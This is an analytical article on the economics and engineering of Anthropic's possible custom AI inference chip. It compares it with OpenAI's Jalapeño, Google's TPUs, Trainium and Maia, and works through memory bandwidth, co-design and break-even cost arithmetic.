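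After the first production chips, OpenAI's next target is 100 megawatts of chips. A rack of 128 Jalapeños and the rack of ordinary processors that controls it together draw about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power roughly 80,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. That is less than a tenth as many chips as the Trainium2s Anthropic uses. OpenAI's long-term goal is a hundred times larger, 10 gigawatts of custom chips by 2029, and depends on later generations. OpenAI says the second generation is well into development and the third is taking shape.

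Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. But OpenAI has said it has no plans to offer Jalapeño to others because it needs so many itself. Both could be true if Microsoft installs the chips in its own data centres to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia for training and will keep buying accelerators from several companies.

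### Why some chips succeeded

Google and Amazon each had enough work for their chips from the start. Google faced having to double its data centres, and Amazon had Alexa and then its cloud customers. Tesla's Dojo had one main task, which Tesla could also do with GPUs or the chips it was already designing for its cars. Meta and Microsoft had at least as much work available as Amazon, but Meta's first chip still failed and Microsoft's Maia 100 still wasn't useful. A large volume of work increases both the benefit of a good chip and the loss from using a poor one.

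How much a chip's workload changes during development seems to matter more. Google's engineers could measure the six programs that would take up their chip's capacity, and Meta had its first real success with recommendation models, which it understood well. Maia 100's designers, by contrast, made reasonable choices for 2019, but the industry had moved to large language models by the time the chip was ready.

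OpenAI responded to this danger by making Jalapeño less specialised than many people expected. The chip handles both phases of inference, so OpenAI does not have to guess years ahead how much capacity each phase will need. It also works well with small matrices, which can leave much of the large multiplier grid in a TPU or Trainium chip idle. OpenAI's engineers got three models running well on it within two months, although none was in the original plan. This is encouraging for Anthropic, whose models also change faster than anyone can design a chip.

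Whether a company uses a chip it has already paid for can depend on the chip's software. TensorFlow made the first TPU easy to adopt, while poor software held back the first Trainium. Anthropic later overcame much of the software problem on Trainium2 by writing its own kernels. OpenAI writes its kernels by hand or with its coding tool, Codex, and some are about 3,000 lines long. Software is easier for an AI developer than for a company that sells chips to everyone, because the developer only has to support the models it wants to run.

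Every company that now depends on its own accelerators has gone through several generations. If Amazon had stopped in 2022, its early chips would look like a failure. But success is partly why these companies built so many generations, since companies keep funding chips that work. Meta and Microsoft are a better test of whether persistence leads to success, because both continued after disappointing starts. Meta's Iris and Microsoft's Maia 200 have not been in use long enough, if at all, to tell.

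OpenAI's Jalapeño is the main exception to the rule that first chips disappoint. Ho, Norrie and others who worked on it had already made chips at Google, and had made their early mistakes there. Anthropic took the same approach by hiring Salek and Chan.

### How Anthropic compares

Anthropic is not the last AI developer to take an interest in chips. The chief executive of the French company Mistral has said that it is considering its own, The Next Web reports. But Anthropic is years behind the companies in this table:

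| Company | First own accelerator in service | Main use today | Design partner and foundry | Known team size | Who uses the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None yet | Not announced, probably inference | None announced; press reports name Broadcom and Samsung | 15 in November 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Planned for the end of 2026 | Inference | Broadcom, TSMC | 40 in February 2025 | OpenAI and probably Microsoft |
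| Meta | By 2024 | Recommendations, with generative AI to follow | Broadcom, TSMC | Not published | Meta |
| Google | 2015 | Training and inference | Broadcom, TSMC | Probably hundreds | Google and its cloud customers |
| Amazon | 2019 | Training and inference | Mostly in-house, TSMC | Probably hundreds | Amazon and its cloud customers |
| Microsoft | By early 2026 | Inference | Reportedly Global Unichip, TSMC | Not published | Microsoft and its cloud customers |

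Anthropic's team had 15 people in November 2026, slightly fewer than OpenAI's had in October 2024. OpenAI reached tapeout 13 months later, after doubling its team within the first few months. Anthropic would have to grow its team about as quickly to match that pace.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft can rent out chips they don't need. Anthropic has no cloud business, so it would have to find enough Claude work for all its chips, including older ones that no longer suit its newest models. OpenAI has no cloud business either and is relying on Microsoft and other partners to house its chips.

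Anthropic's most unusual advantage is its experience with Trainium and TPUs. Its engineers have run Claude on these two families of custom chips for years, so they know in detail which design choices help or hinder it. OpenAI, by contrast, ran its models almost exclusively on Nvidia's GPUs before Jalapeño.

The same experience makes the chip harder to justify. Anthropic's chip has to improve on Trainium and TPUs, whereas Jalapeño mainly has to improve on GPUs that Nvidia sells at a high profit. Anthropic's engineers have already tuned Trainium and TPUs for Claude, and the next generations may include changes they asked for. If the chip falls short, Anthropic can drop it and keep buying from Amazon and Google, much as Meta turned back to Nvidia in 2022.

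## What designing the chip and Claude together could gain

Anthropic's stated reason for making its own chip is co-design, which means choosing the chip's features and the model's structure together. In the simplest version of the argument, given by SiliconANGLE, an off-the-shelf accelerator may have slightly more or less memory than a model needs, and a company that designs both the chip and the model can remove the mismatch. The possible gain depends on where accelerators lose time when running a model like Claude. During inference, most of the lost time is due to memory.

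### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Prefill, which reads the prompt, and decode, which writes the answer, both use attention. In attention, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token. The "key" determines which later tokens the token is relevant to, and the "value" is the information it passes on to them. Neither list changes afterwards, so the software stores both in the key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recalculating them for every new token.

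During prefill, the chip has the whole prompt from the start, so it can use each parameter it reads from memory for thousands of tokens. A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 100 billion parameters, each token needs about 200 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 2,000 trillion. A chip that does 5,000 trillion operations a second takes at least 0.4 seconds. If each parameter takes up one byte and the memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, reading them all once takes only 0.0125 seconds, so arithmetic speed limits prefill.

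During decode, the chip has to read all the parameters again for each new token of the answer, so memory speed is the limit.

### A worked example

In this example, the same invented model has 100 gigabytes of parameters, and the accelerators that run it can read 8 terabytes a second in total. Each decode step takes at least 100 ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125 seconds, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second, before counting the time to read the KV cache.

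If 16 users share each read of the parameters and each has 5 GB of cache, a step reads 100 + 16 × 5 = 180 GB and takes 22.5 milliseconds. Each user now waits longer for a token, but the total output is almost nine times higher. Storing each parameter in half a byte (4 bits) raises it further:

| | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
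| One user, cache ignored | 100 GB | 80 | 80 |
| 16 users with 5 GB of cache each | 180 GB | 44 | 711 |
| The same 16 users, half-byte parameters | 130 GB | 62 | 985 |

Nearly all of the arithmetic capacity is idle in every case. Google's TPU 8i reads 8.6 terabytes a second, close to the speed in the example, and can do 10,100 trillion 4-bit operations a second (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). Producing 985 tokens a second takes 197 trillion operations a second, or about 2% of that capacity. Including the arithmetic for attention would raise the figure a little.

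Adding more users doesn't solve the problem. Each additional token requires reading another 5 GB of cache, so the total can't exceed 8,000 ÷ 5 = 1,600 tokens a second, which would still use only about 3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Memory also limits the number of users, because a TPU 8i's 288 GB has room for only 37 users' caches alongside the one-byte parameters.

*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports the same trade-off in measurements on a real chip, an Nvidia B300 GPU running Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Going from one user to 16 raised total output from 445 to 2,346 tokens a second and cut the energy per token by about two-thirds, but each user waited three times as long between tokens. Total output rose about fivefold instead of sixteenfold because each step took longer, mainly to read the additional users'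 caches.

### Smaller numbers

In the example, storing each parameter in half a byte raises output by 39%, but the lower precision could make the model's answers worse.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek fitted a large model to 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. DeepSeek trained much of the model with 8-bit numbers. In tests on two versions of an earlier model, doing so reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training.

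DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, as Anthropic's did on Trainium2, but the H800's matrix units couldn't apply the scales. The GPU had to move partial results to its general-purpose units for that step, which took time. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips can apply the scales in their matrix units.

DeepSeek also tried a format of its own, LogFMT, which stores the logarithms of numbers. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version gave more accurate training than the two standard 8-bit formats. A 10-bit version was about as good as 16 bits for data sent between chips. But DeepSeek gave up the format because the H800 had to convert the numbers back before it could multiply them, which could add 50% to 100% overhead to sending them.

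A company with its own chip could have added a circuit for the conversion. This is good evidence that controlling the hardware can make new formats practical, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic would gain. Chip suppliers add widely useful formats anyway. Google's TPU 8t, for example, handles 4-bit numbers directly, which doubles the speed of its matrix unit. Anthropic would gain only as much as the best format for Claude improves on the best one its suppliers already offer.

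### More memory, less arithmetic

If decode leaves most of a chip's multipliers idle, a designer could remove some of them. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) simulated cut-down versions of Nvidia's H100 running a model of 176 billion parameters. Halving the number of processor cores made decode only 22% slower, and reducing the memory speed by 40% made prefill only 17% slower.

In *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to choose the hardware for each part of inference. For attention during decode, the search chose the fastest memory available, at 8 terabytes a second, and 25 to 250 trillion operations a second. That is about the memory speed of a TPU 8i, with a small fraction of its arithmetic speed. For prefill, the search mostly chose 20,000 trillion operations a second and much slower memory.

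Memory is expensive, however. Ma and Patterson report that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became cheaper. They suggest adding stacks of flash memory, the type used in phones and solid-state drives. A flash stack could deliver data as fast as the HBM4 stack they compare it with, and hold 512 GB instead of 48 GB. But flash takes far longer to start each read and wears out with repeated writes, so it would suit a model's parameters, which don't change during inference, but not the KV cache, which changes with every token.

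Ma and Patterson also suggest putting processor and memory in one stack, as Samsung's zHBM does. Placing the computing circuits in the base of an ordinary high-bandwidth memory stack would keep the same speed and use a half to a third of the power. To limit the heat, they propose running the processor slowly. Decode could tolerate this because it needs little arithmetic.

### Keeping data on the chip

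A chip can avoid slow reads by keeping data in its own fast memory. The TPU 8i has 384 MB of this memory, three times as much as its predecessor. Vahdat writes that Google chose the size to suit the KV caches of reasoning models.

How much of a conversation fits in a chip's memory depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3 caches 70 kilobytes per token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B caches 516, according to Zhao and colleagues. The TPU 8i's on-chip memory could hold the cache for about 5,500 tokens of a conversation with DeepSeek-V3, or about 740 with Llama. Spreading the cache over many chips makes room for longer conversations.

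DeepSeek saved this memory by changing the model. Attention normally has many "heads", which track different relationships in the text and need large sets of keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 learns during training to compress all of these into one short list per token, and stores only that list.

If the invented model could shrink its cache by the same factor, each user's 5 GB would become about 0.7 GB. With half-byte parameters, 16 users would then get about 2,100 tokens a second in total instead of 985. Anthropic could make this improvement on its current hardware, if it hasn't already.

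Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who work at the chip company Exstill, went much further and designed a chip that keeps all of a model's parameters and caches in on-chip memory. The model's structure is fixed in the circuits, but its owner can load new parameters after retraining.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared the energy used per token with the energy of the model's arithmetic alone. For Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 tokens of text, the arithmetic takes 0.89 millijoules. The B300 used 391 to 1,120 times as much. A chip designed for the unchanged model would use 3.4 times the arithmetic energy, or about 3 millijoules, and have room for one conversation. When they redesigned the model as well, without lowering its quality, the total fell almost sixfold to 0.52 millijoules, and the chip had room for 12 conversations.

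The company that designed the chip expects it, with 12 users, to be 110 times faster than a B300 and to use 690 times less energy. These are estimates for a chip that nobody has made, and the company acknowledges that better GPU software would roughly halve the lead.

The approach also works only for small models. The 100 GB of parameters in the worked example would fill the on-chip memory of about 260 TPU 8i chips. Anthropic might still find it useful for a small model that works alongside Claude, such as the drafting model in speculative decoding. In Exstill's simulations, such drafting made large open models up to 6.6 times faster for a single user.

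### Links between chips

Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. This saves arithmetic, but the experts are on different chips, which have to exchange data in every layer.

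Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this exchange can limit decode. In their example, each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. The system sends each token to nine experts and collects the results. Each token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. The total is 32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes, or about 6 MB, which takes 121 microseconds to move over a link that carries 50 GB a second.

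The system alternates between two groups of tokens so that one can use the links while the other uses the multipliers. This doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. The model's 61 layers then take 14.8 milliseconds, so a user gets at most 67 tokens a second. With links that carry 900 GB a second, the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. Real systems would be slower in both cases, but the comparison shows that faster memory alone may not make such a model fast.

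DeepSeek couldn't change its GPUs, so it designed its model to suit them. Links between GPUs in the same machine were about four times as fast as links between machines. DeepSeek put 32 of each layer's 256 experts on each of eight machines and made the model choose each token's experts from no more than four machines. Each token had to be sent to a machine only once and could then travel over the faster internal links, so this limit halved the maximum traffic on the slow links. Even so, up to 20 of each GPU's cores had to handle communication during training instead of the model's calculations.

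Google was able to give the TPU 8i a separate circuit for combining results from different cores, which makes this step up to five times faster. It also changed the network. In a conventional TPU grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, where each row, column and layer forms a ring, a message may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach its destination. In the new layout it needs at most seven. Gupta and Mugazambi say this reduces delays by up to 50% in work that involves a lot of communication.

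Ma and Patterson explain that the number of hops matters so much in inference because the messages are small, so the delay before each one arrives is usually more important than the amount of data a link can carry. If Claude uses experts, Anthropic could choose their number and size to match the network around its own chip.

### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Because the two phases need different hardware, DeepSeek and others already run them on separate groups of machines and send the KV cache from one group to the other. The next step is to design a different chip for each phase.

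Zhang and colleagues designed such a pair, starting from the H100. Their prefill chip has larger multiplier grids and the cheaper memory found in gaming graphics cards. In simulation it was 8% faster than the H100 at prefill and cost 52% less. The decode chip has high-bandwidth memory but only about half the H100's matrix arithmetic. It reached 97% of the H100's decode speed with a 28% lower power rating.

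Clusters that combined both chips cost 19% to 41% less than GPU clusters with the same performance. These costs include the processors and memory but not packaging or design. That is a serious omission for Anthropic, which would have to pay for two designs and find enough engineers to work on them.

The benefit also depends on how long prompts are relative to answers. Forys and colleagues simulated custom chips with eight models and found that separating the phases reduced output for every model when the answer was at least as long as the prompt. When the prompt was 100 times longer than the answer, separating them raised output for seven of the eight models. Dividing the work further, with different chips for attention and for the rest of the model in each phase, raised output by 5% to 92%.

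The two studies are consistent because the requests Zhang and colleagues used involved mostly reading. Their typical coding request had a prompt of 1,500 tokens and an answer of 13, and their typical chat had a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and an answer of about 130. Coding agents such as Claude Code also read far more than they write, so separate chips might suit them. But Anthropic would have to predict the mix of reading and writing years in advance. OpenAI avoided this by making Jalapeño handle both.

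### Changing everything at once

Most of this evidence comes from changing either the chip or the model. *Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) tested whether changing a chip and its software together helps. The study simulated the Ventus GPU design running Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. Improving only the software reduced the time for the slowest test case to 93% of the original. Changing the chip as well, without making it larger, reduced that time to 43% of the original.

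Such gains come from combinations of chip and software changes that a company can easily miss if it designs the two separately. In a second simulation, Ding and Shang divided the matrices into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers. This was slower on the original chip, so an engineer who could change only the software would have rejected it. But the same block size was part of the best design once the chip's registers, cache and matrix unit could change too.

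The result is encouraging, but the model had only half a billion parameters and the prompts were at most 512 tokens long. Nvidia, Google and Amazon have spent years tuning their accelerators for language models, so those probably have less room for improvement. Ding and Shang left the model unchanged, whereas Anthropic wants to design future versions of Claude and the chip together.

### Models may change faster than chips

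The main objection to co-design is that the model may have changed by the time the chip is ready. Ding and Shang note that new models can change the demands on hardware within months, while a new chip takes years. If Anthropic's chip arrives in 2028, its designers will have to settle most of its features in 2026 or 2027, and the chip may have to run new versions of Claude for several years after it arrives. Microsoft's Maia 100 ran into this problem.

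Even modest changes to a model can determine whether splitting its work across several kinds of chip increases output. Forys and colleagues varied one feature at a time and measured the effect of using four kinds of chip instead of one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the split nearly doubled output when the model used a quarter of its normal number of experts per token, but cut output by 62% when it used eight times the normal number. For GLM-4.6, the split reduced output by 19% when the stored cache was very small and doubled it when the cache was large. Researchers may change these features in any new model, usually to improve its answers.

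A larger change to the model could leave the chip with the wrong balance of arithmetic and memory. Ma and Patterson discuss diffusion models, which produce all the tokens of an answer at once and then refine them in several passes. These need more arithmetic but no more memory, the opposite of what a decode chip offers. Other researchers are working on alternatives to attention that would make a large KV cache unnecessary.

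The usual argument for designing the chip and model together is that Anthropic knows which models it will train next and which experiments look promising, while a supplier knows only what its customers choose to reveal. Anthropic can also fit a later model to a finished chip, as DeepSeek did with the H800. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which a model designed for a particular device ran as fast as Qwen2.5-0.5B and had 19% lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better.

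Designers can also make a chip flexible enough to stay useful after some changes. Zhang and colleagues ran chat requests on the cluster they had designed for coding, and coding requests on the cluster they had designed for chat. The clusters still cost 23% and 11% less than GPU clusters with the same output.

This reply is convincing for the next model or two but much weaker after that, because nobody at Anthropic can know in 2026 what Claude will look like in 2030. Fitting a model to a chip also makes the model worse if researchers have to give up a better structure because the chip would run it slowly.

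Co-design is also harder for Anthropic because Claude must run well on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs too. The 200,000 chips reported in October would be a very small part of Anthropic's hardware, so designing Claude's largest models around them would make little sense. At first, Anthropic would probably adapt the chip to Claude much more than the reverse. It could do more co-design with a smaller model that runs only on its own chips.

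### What Anthropic would gain over TPUs and Trainium

Anthropic's suppliers already design chips and AI models together. Google designed its latest TPUs with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Vahdat describes them as "Co-designed for Gemini, open for everyone". Features that help Gemini, such as faster links and more on-chip memory, should often help Claude too. Google says the TPU 8i offers up to 80% better performance per dollar than its predecessor, so Anthropic's chip would have to compete with the chips Google and Amazon are selling by 2028.

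Anthropic can also influence those chips. Its engineers already advise Amazon's designers, and it may have growing influence at Google. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) predicts that Anthropic will use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. In its job listing for chip engineers, Anthropic says it already works with partners "from the chip level up" and presents the new team as an extension of that work.

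With its own chip, Anthropic would have the final decision when its needs differ from other customers'. It could support an unusual number format or leave out circuits that Claude doesn't use. The TPU 8t, for instance, has a special unit for the large-table lookups that many other kinds of model need. This advantage may be fairly small, since Google has already replaced that unit in the TPU 8i with one more useful for language models.

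Secrecy may be a more lasting advantage. If Anthropic wants a future TPU to suit a future Claude, it has to share its plans years ahead with Google, which develops a competing model. Any feature that Google or Amazon adds at Anthropic's request may also help their other customers. If Anthropic designed the chip itself, it could keep both its plans and the features to itself.

Nobody has published a comparison between a chip designed for one developer's models and a TPU or Trainium chip of the same generation. The most relevant figures are the savings of 19% to 41% that Zhang and colleagues found, but those come from simulated comparisons with GPUs. Similar savings over the best chips Anthropic can already buy would be a good result for its first chip.

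A chip used only to serve Claude to customers would also affect less than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly for research and development. Even if the chip cut the cost of serving customers by 41%, total computing spending would fall by less than 14%. The saving could be larger if Anthropic also used the chip for research. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from large numbers of its own answers, and Zhao and colleagues point out that training can be delayed if the model produces those answers slowly.

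## What a custom chip costs and when it pays for itself

Designing an advanced AI chip can cost roughly half a billion dollars, industry sources told Reuters in April 2026. The cost is so high because companies need skilled engineers and have to make sure manufacturing doesn't introduce defects, according to NDTV's version of the report. Whether Anthropic would get the money back depends on how much of Claude's work the chip takes over and how much more cheaply it does that work than a TPU, Trainium or GPU.

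The estimate is older than Anthropic's project. In February 2025 Reuters' sources said that a single version of a chip like OpenAI's could cost as much as $500 million, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* covered the same report but wrote "upwards of $500 million", which makes the figure a minimum instead of a maximum. Reuters didn't name its sources either time, and the 2026 figure may repeat the earlier one, so the estimate is a rough guide to scale.

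### What the half billion pays for

Reuters gave no breakdown, but most chip projects have similar expenses. Engineering is usually the largest, because many people spend two or three years writing, checking and laying out the logic. Some of them work for the chip's owner and others for the design partner, which charges a one-off fee known as "non-recurring engineering". The owner also licenses circuit blocks such as memory interfaces, usually for an upfront fee and sometimes for a royalty on each chip. It rents design software from specialist companies such as Siemens and needs many servers to run the simulations.

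At tapeout, the owner pays the foundry for the masks, and a chip on one of the newest processes needs dozens of them. The owner then pays for test runs, which include the first wafers, their packaging, and the boards and machines engineers use to look for faults. A respin requires paying again for some of the masks and most of the testing.

The blog Live in the Future estimated that OpenAI's Jalapeño required $200 million to $350 million for masks, wafers and initial production, and $100 million to $200 million for Broadcom's engineering fees. It also assumed that OpenAI had 20 engineers, each paid roughly $500,000 a year. With one year of their pay, these expenses total $310 million to $560 million, which is close to Reuters' figure.

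This is weak support, because the blog describes its calculation as rough and possibly wrong. The blog also says Jalapeño uses an older type of memory than the HBM4 that Shan and colleagues describe. Reuters reported in 2025 that a typical tapeout costs only tens of millions of dollars, so wafers and early production would have to make up most of the blog's largest cost item.

Anthropic's 15 chip engineers could together earn about $7 million a year in salaries, not counting shares, which are worth more than salaries at Anthropic. The company spent $1.711 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion in stock-based pay, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. If the chip engineers get shares in the same proportion, each would cost about $1.4 million a year and the whole team about $20 million.

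At that rate, 100 engineers would cost about $400 million over three years. Reuters' estimate therefore makes sense for a team several times larger than Anthropic's, or for a small team that pays a partner to do much of the work.

### What the estimate leaves out

The $500 million covers the design of one version of the chip. Reuters' sources said in 2025 that the software and hardware to go with it could double the cost to about $1 billion. The extra money would pay for boards, racks and cooling, and for the compiler and kernels, which engineers have to keep improving for as long as the chip is in use.

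A foundry may also ask a new customer to pay for capacity in advance. The payment goes toward the customer's wafers, so it isn't an extra cost if all goes well. But it ties up cash for a year or more, and the customer could lose some of it by cancelling the chip or missing its place in the schedule.

Manufacturing is a separate cost. *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rapidus, a new foundry, plans to charge around $20,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, similar to Samsung's price, when it opens in 2027. At that price, the wafers for the reported first batch of 200,000 Anthropic chips would cost $134 million if half the chips worked and $660 million if only a tenth did. Memory, packaging and testing would cost extra.

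Each later generation adds to the cost. Three generations at $500 million each would cost $1.5 billion. A single chip could cost as much if design, software and servers took $1 billion and the chip then needed a major redesign.

### The break-even rule

A custom chip pays for itself when the total saving equals the cost of designing it. The spending it has to replace is therefore the design cost divided by the fraction saved:

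spending to replace = design cost ÷ fraction saved

"Spending" here means what Anthropic would have paid its suppliers for the same work. The fraction saved is the share of that amount left after subtracting the cost of making and running its own chips. If the work costs $100 on a rented accelerator and $80 on Anthropic's chip, the fraction is 20%.

A $500 million design that saves 20% has to replace $2.5 billion of spending. If the design costs $1.5 billion and saves only 10%, it has to replace $15 billion:

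| Design cost | 10% saved | 20% saved | 40% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion | $3.75 billion |

Under its October 2025 agreement with Google, Anthropic expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on up to a million TPUs, which gives a rough idea of how many chips these sums represent. If that means $20 billion to $50 billion for a million, each TPU costs $20,000 to $50,000 over the life of the agreement. A batch of 200,000 Anthropic chips, each doing the work of one TPU, would then replace $4 billion to $10 billion of spending. A 20% saving on that spending would repay $500 million. Repaying $1.5 billion from a 10% saving would take 300,000 to 750,000 chips.

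### What a year's delay does

A delay reduces the saving from a custom chip, because suppliers keep improving theirs. Suppose Anthropic plans a chip for 2028 that does $100 worth of rented work for $80. If the chip arrives a year late, and suppliers have meanwhile cut the price of the same work to $85, it saves $5 in every $85, or about 6%. A $500 million design then has to replace $8.5 billion of spending to pay for itself, instead of $2.5 billion. If suppliers cut their price to $80 or less, the chip never recovers its design cost.

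Suppliers could easily improve at that rate. Google advertises up to 80% more performance per dollar for the TPU 8i, which would cut the cost of the same work by up to 44% in one generation. That is a supplier's best case, and prices may fall more slowly while accelerators are scarce. Even so, a 20% advantage could disappear in well under a year.

During the lost year, Anthropic would also pay its suppliers' full price and keep paying its engineers. Delays are common, and Microsoft's Maia 200 was also delayed.

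### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spends enough to make even a $15 billion threshold plausible. On 26 October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent even more in the third quarter alone, $9.863 billion. At that rate, it spends $500 million on compute in less than five days.

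Anthropic can therefore afford to design a chip, and is limited more by engineers and time than by money. At the end of September it had about $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Its price cuts reduced revenue by an estimated $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is more than Reuters' estimate of the cost of designing a chip.

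But most of the bill is for research, and a chip that does only inference for customers could replace less than a third of the total. By Downing's figures, serving customers cost less than $3 billion in six months. If it made up the same share of the bill in the third quarter, it cost less than $3.3 billion in those three months, or about $13 billion over a year.

Anthropic's first chip would probably take over a small part of this. If it handled a tenth, or $1.3 billion a year, it would need almost two years to reach the $2.5 billion threshold and more than 11 years to reach $15 billion, and few accelerators stay competitive for 11 years.

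The cost of serving customers should be much higher by 2028. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. If the cost of serving customers only doubled each year, it would reach $52 billion by 2028. Saving a tenth of that would repay the cheaper design in about six months and the more expensive one in about three years. However, the chip may be unable to reduce much of this spending, because Anthropic can't save money it has already promised to suppliers. It has plans for up to $567 billion of compute, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

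Some research compute also goes to inference, including part of reinforcement learning and Claude's work as a research assistant. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The same share of the research part of the first-half bill would be about $700 million. One week is a small sample, and the 12% may include training experiments that Claude ran, which an inference chip couldn't run.

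The split of computing between research and customers could also change. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow development of the most advanced models. An inference chip would become more useful if less of Anthropic's computing went to training. A chip that could also train models would be less vulnerable to such changes, but harder to design.

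The chip would improve Anthropic's profits only modestly, and far less than growth already has. Anthropic's spending on compute fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the prospectus. Even if Anthropic moved all its customers' requests to its own chips and saved 20%, it would save less than four cents per dollar of revenue. That would still be more than $2 billion a year at the third quarter's revenue.

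Anthropic can also save money more simply, by moving off short-term compute. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term agreements. Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace this with cheaper capacity as dedicated data centres open. A custom chip would look very profitable compared with the short-term compute of 2026, but by the time the chip arrives, it will probably have to beat the cheaper long-term contracts.

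### How much could Anthropic save?

One source of savings is the profit that suppliers make. Nvidia earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last financial year, according to Fortune (2026), so it kept 56 cents of every dollar after expenses and taxes. Its gross margin was about 71%, which means a chip it sells for $100 costs it roughly $29 to make and supply.

Anthropic couldn't save all of the remaining $71. Nvidia spends part of it on chip design and software, which Anthropic would have to provide for its own chip. Anthropic would also make far fewer chips, so its design cost per chip would be higher. A $1 billion design cost comes to $5,000 per chip if spread over 200,000 chips, but only about $330 for a supplier that makes three million.

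Broadcom is also very profitable. In its 2025 financial year it earned $23.1 billion, about 36% of its $63.9 billion revenue. Around two-fifths of that revenue came from software, and the company doesn't report its profit on custom accelerators separately. If Broadcom became Anthropic's design partner, as the October press reports suggest, Anthropic would still pay Broadcom's margin and would avoid only the margin of the company that rents it the accelerators.

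SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that Google's cost of owning and running a seventh-generation TPU was about 44% below the cost of Nvidia's GB200, and that an outside customer such as Anthropic could still pay about 30% less than for the GB200. If an hour on the GB200 costs $1.00, an hour on the TPU costs Google 56 cents and the customer 70 cents. Google's margin is 14 cents, or 20% of what the customer pays.

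An Anthropic chip that was as good as that TPU, and as cheap to make and run, would therefore save 20% before design costs, the same as in the $2.5 billion example. To save more, Anthropic would need a better chip, which is why it needs the gains from co-design. It could easily save less, because this would be its first chip and it would make few of them.

Most of the other evidence compares custom chips with GPUs, and much of it comes from the companies that designed the custom chips. Amazon has advertised 30 to 40% better price-performance for Trainium2 than for the Nvidia machines it rented out at the time, so the same work would cost 23 to 29% less. Microsoft claims 30% more performance per dollar for Maia 200, which is equivalent to a 23% lower cost. These claims agree fairly well, but they may be based on the tasks that suit each chip best. Shan and colleagues, who don't sell chips,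 found that OpenAI's Jalapeño was almost equal to Nvidia's Rubin in tokens per dollar.

Savings of 20 to 30% over GPUs therefore seem realistic for a good custom chip. Anthropic already gets much of this saving by using Trainium and TPUs. Saving another 10% compared with those would be a respectable result for its first chip. At that rate, even the $500 million design would have to replace $5 billion of spending to pay for itself.

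### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2024 that a competitor's chip could be free and still not be cheap enough. In 2025 he asked why a company would build a custom chip that is no better than one it can buy. The argument about free chips is better than it sounds, though Nvidia gains if its customers accept either one.

It applies when a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity and can sell everything it produces. Anthropic's first-half revenue was $16.3 billion and serving customers cost less than $3 billion, so each dollar spent on serving brought in about $5.50 or more. Suppose that, of this $5.50, 60 cents pays for chips, 40 cents pays for the building, electricity and everything else, and Anthropic keeps the remaining $4.50.

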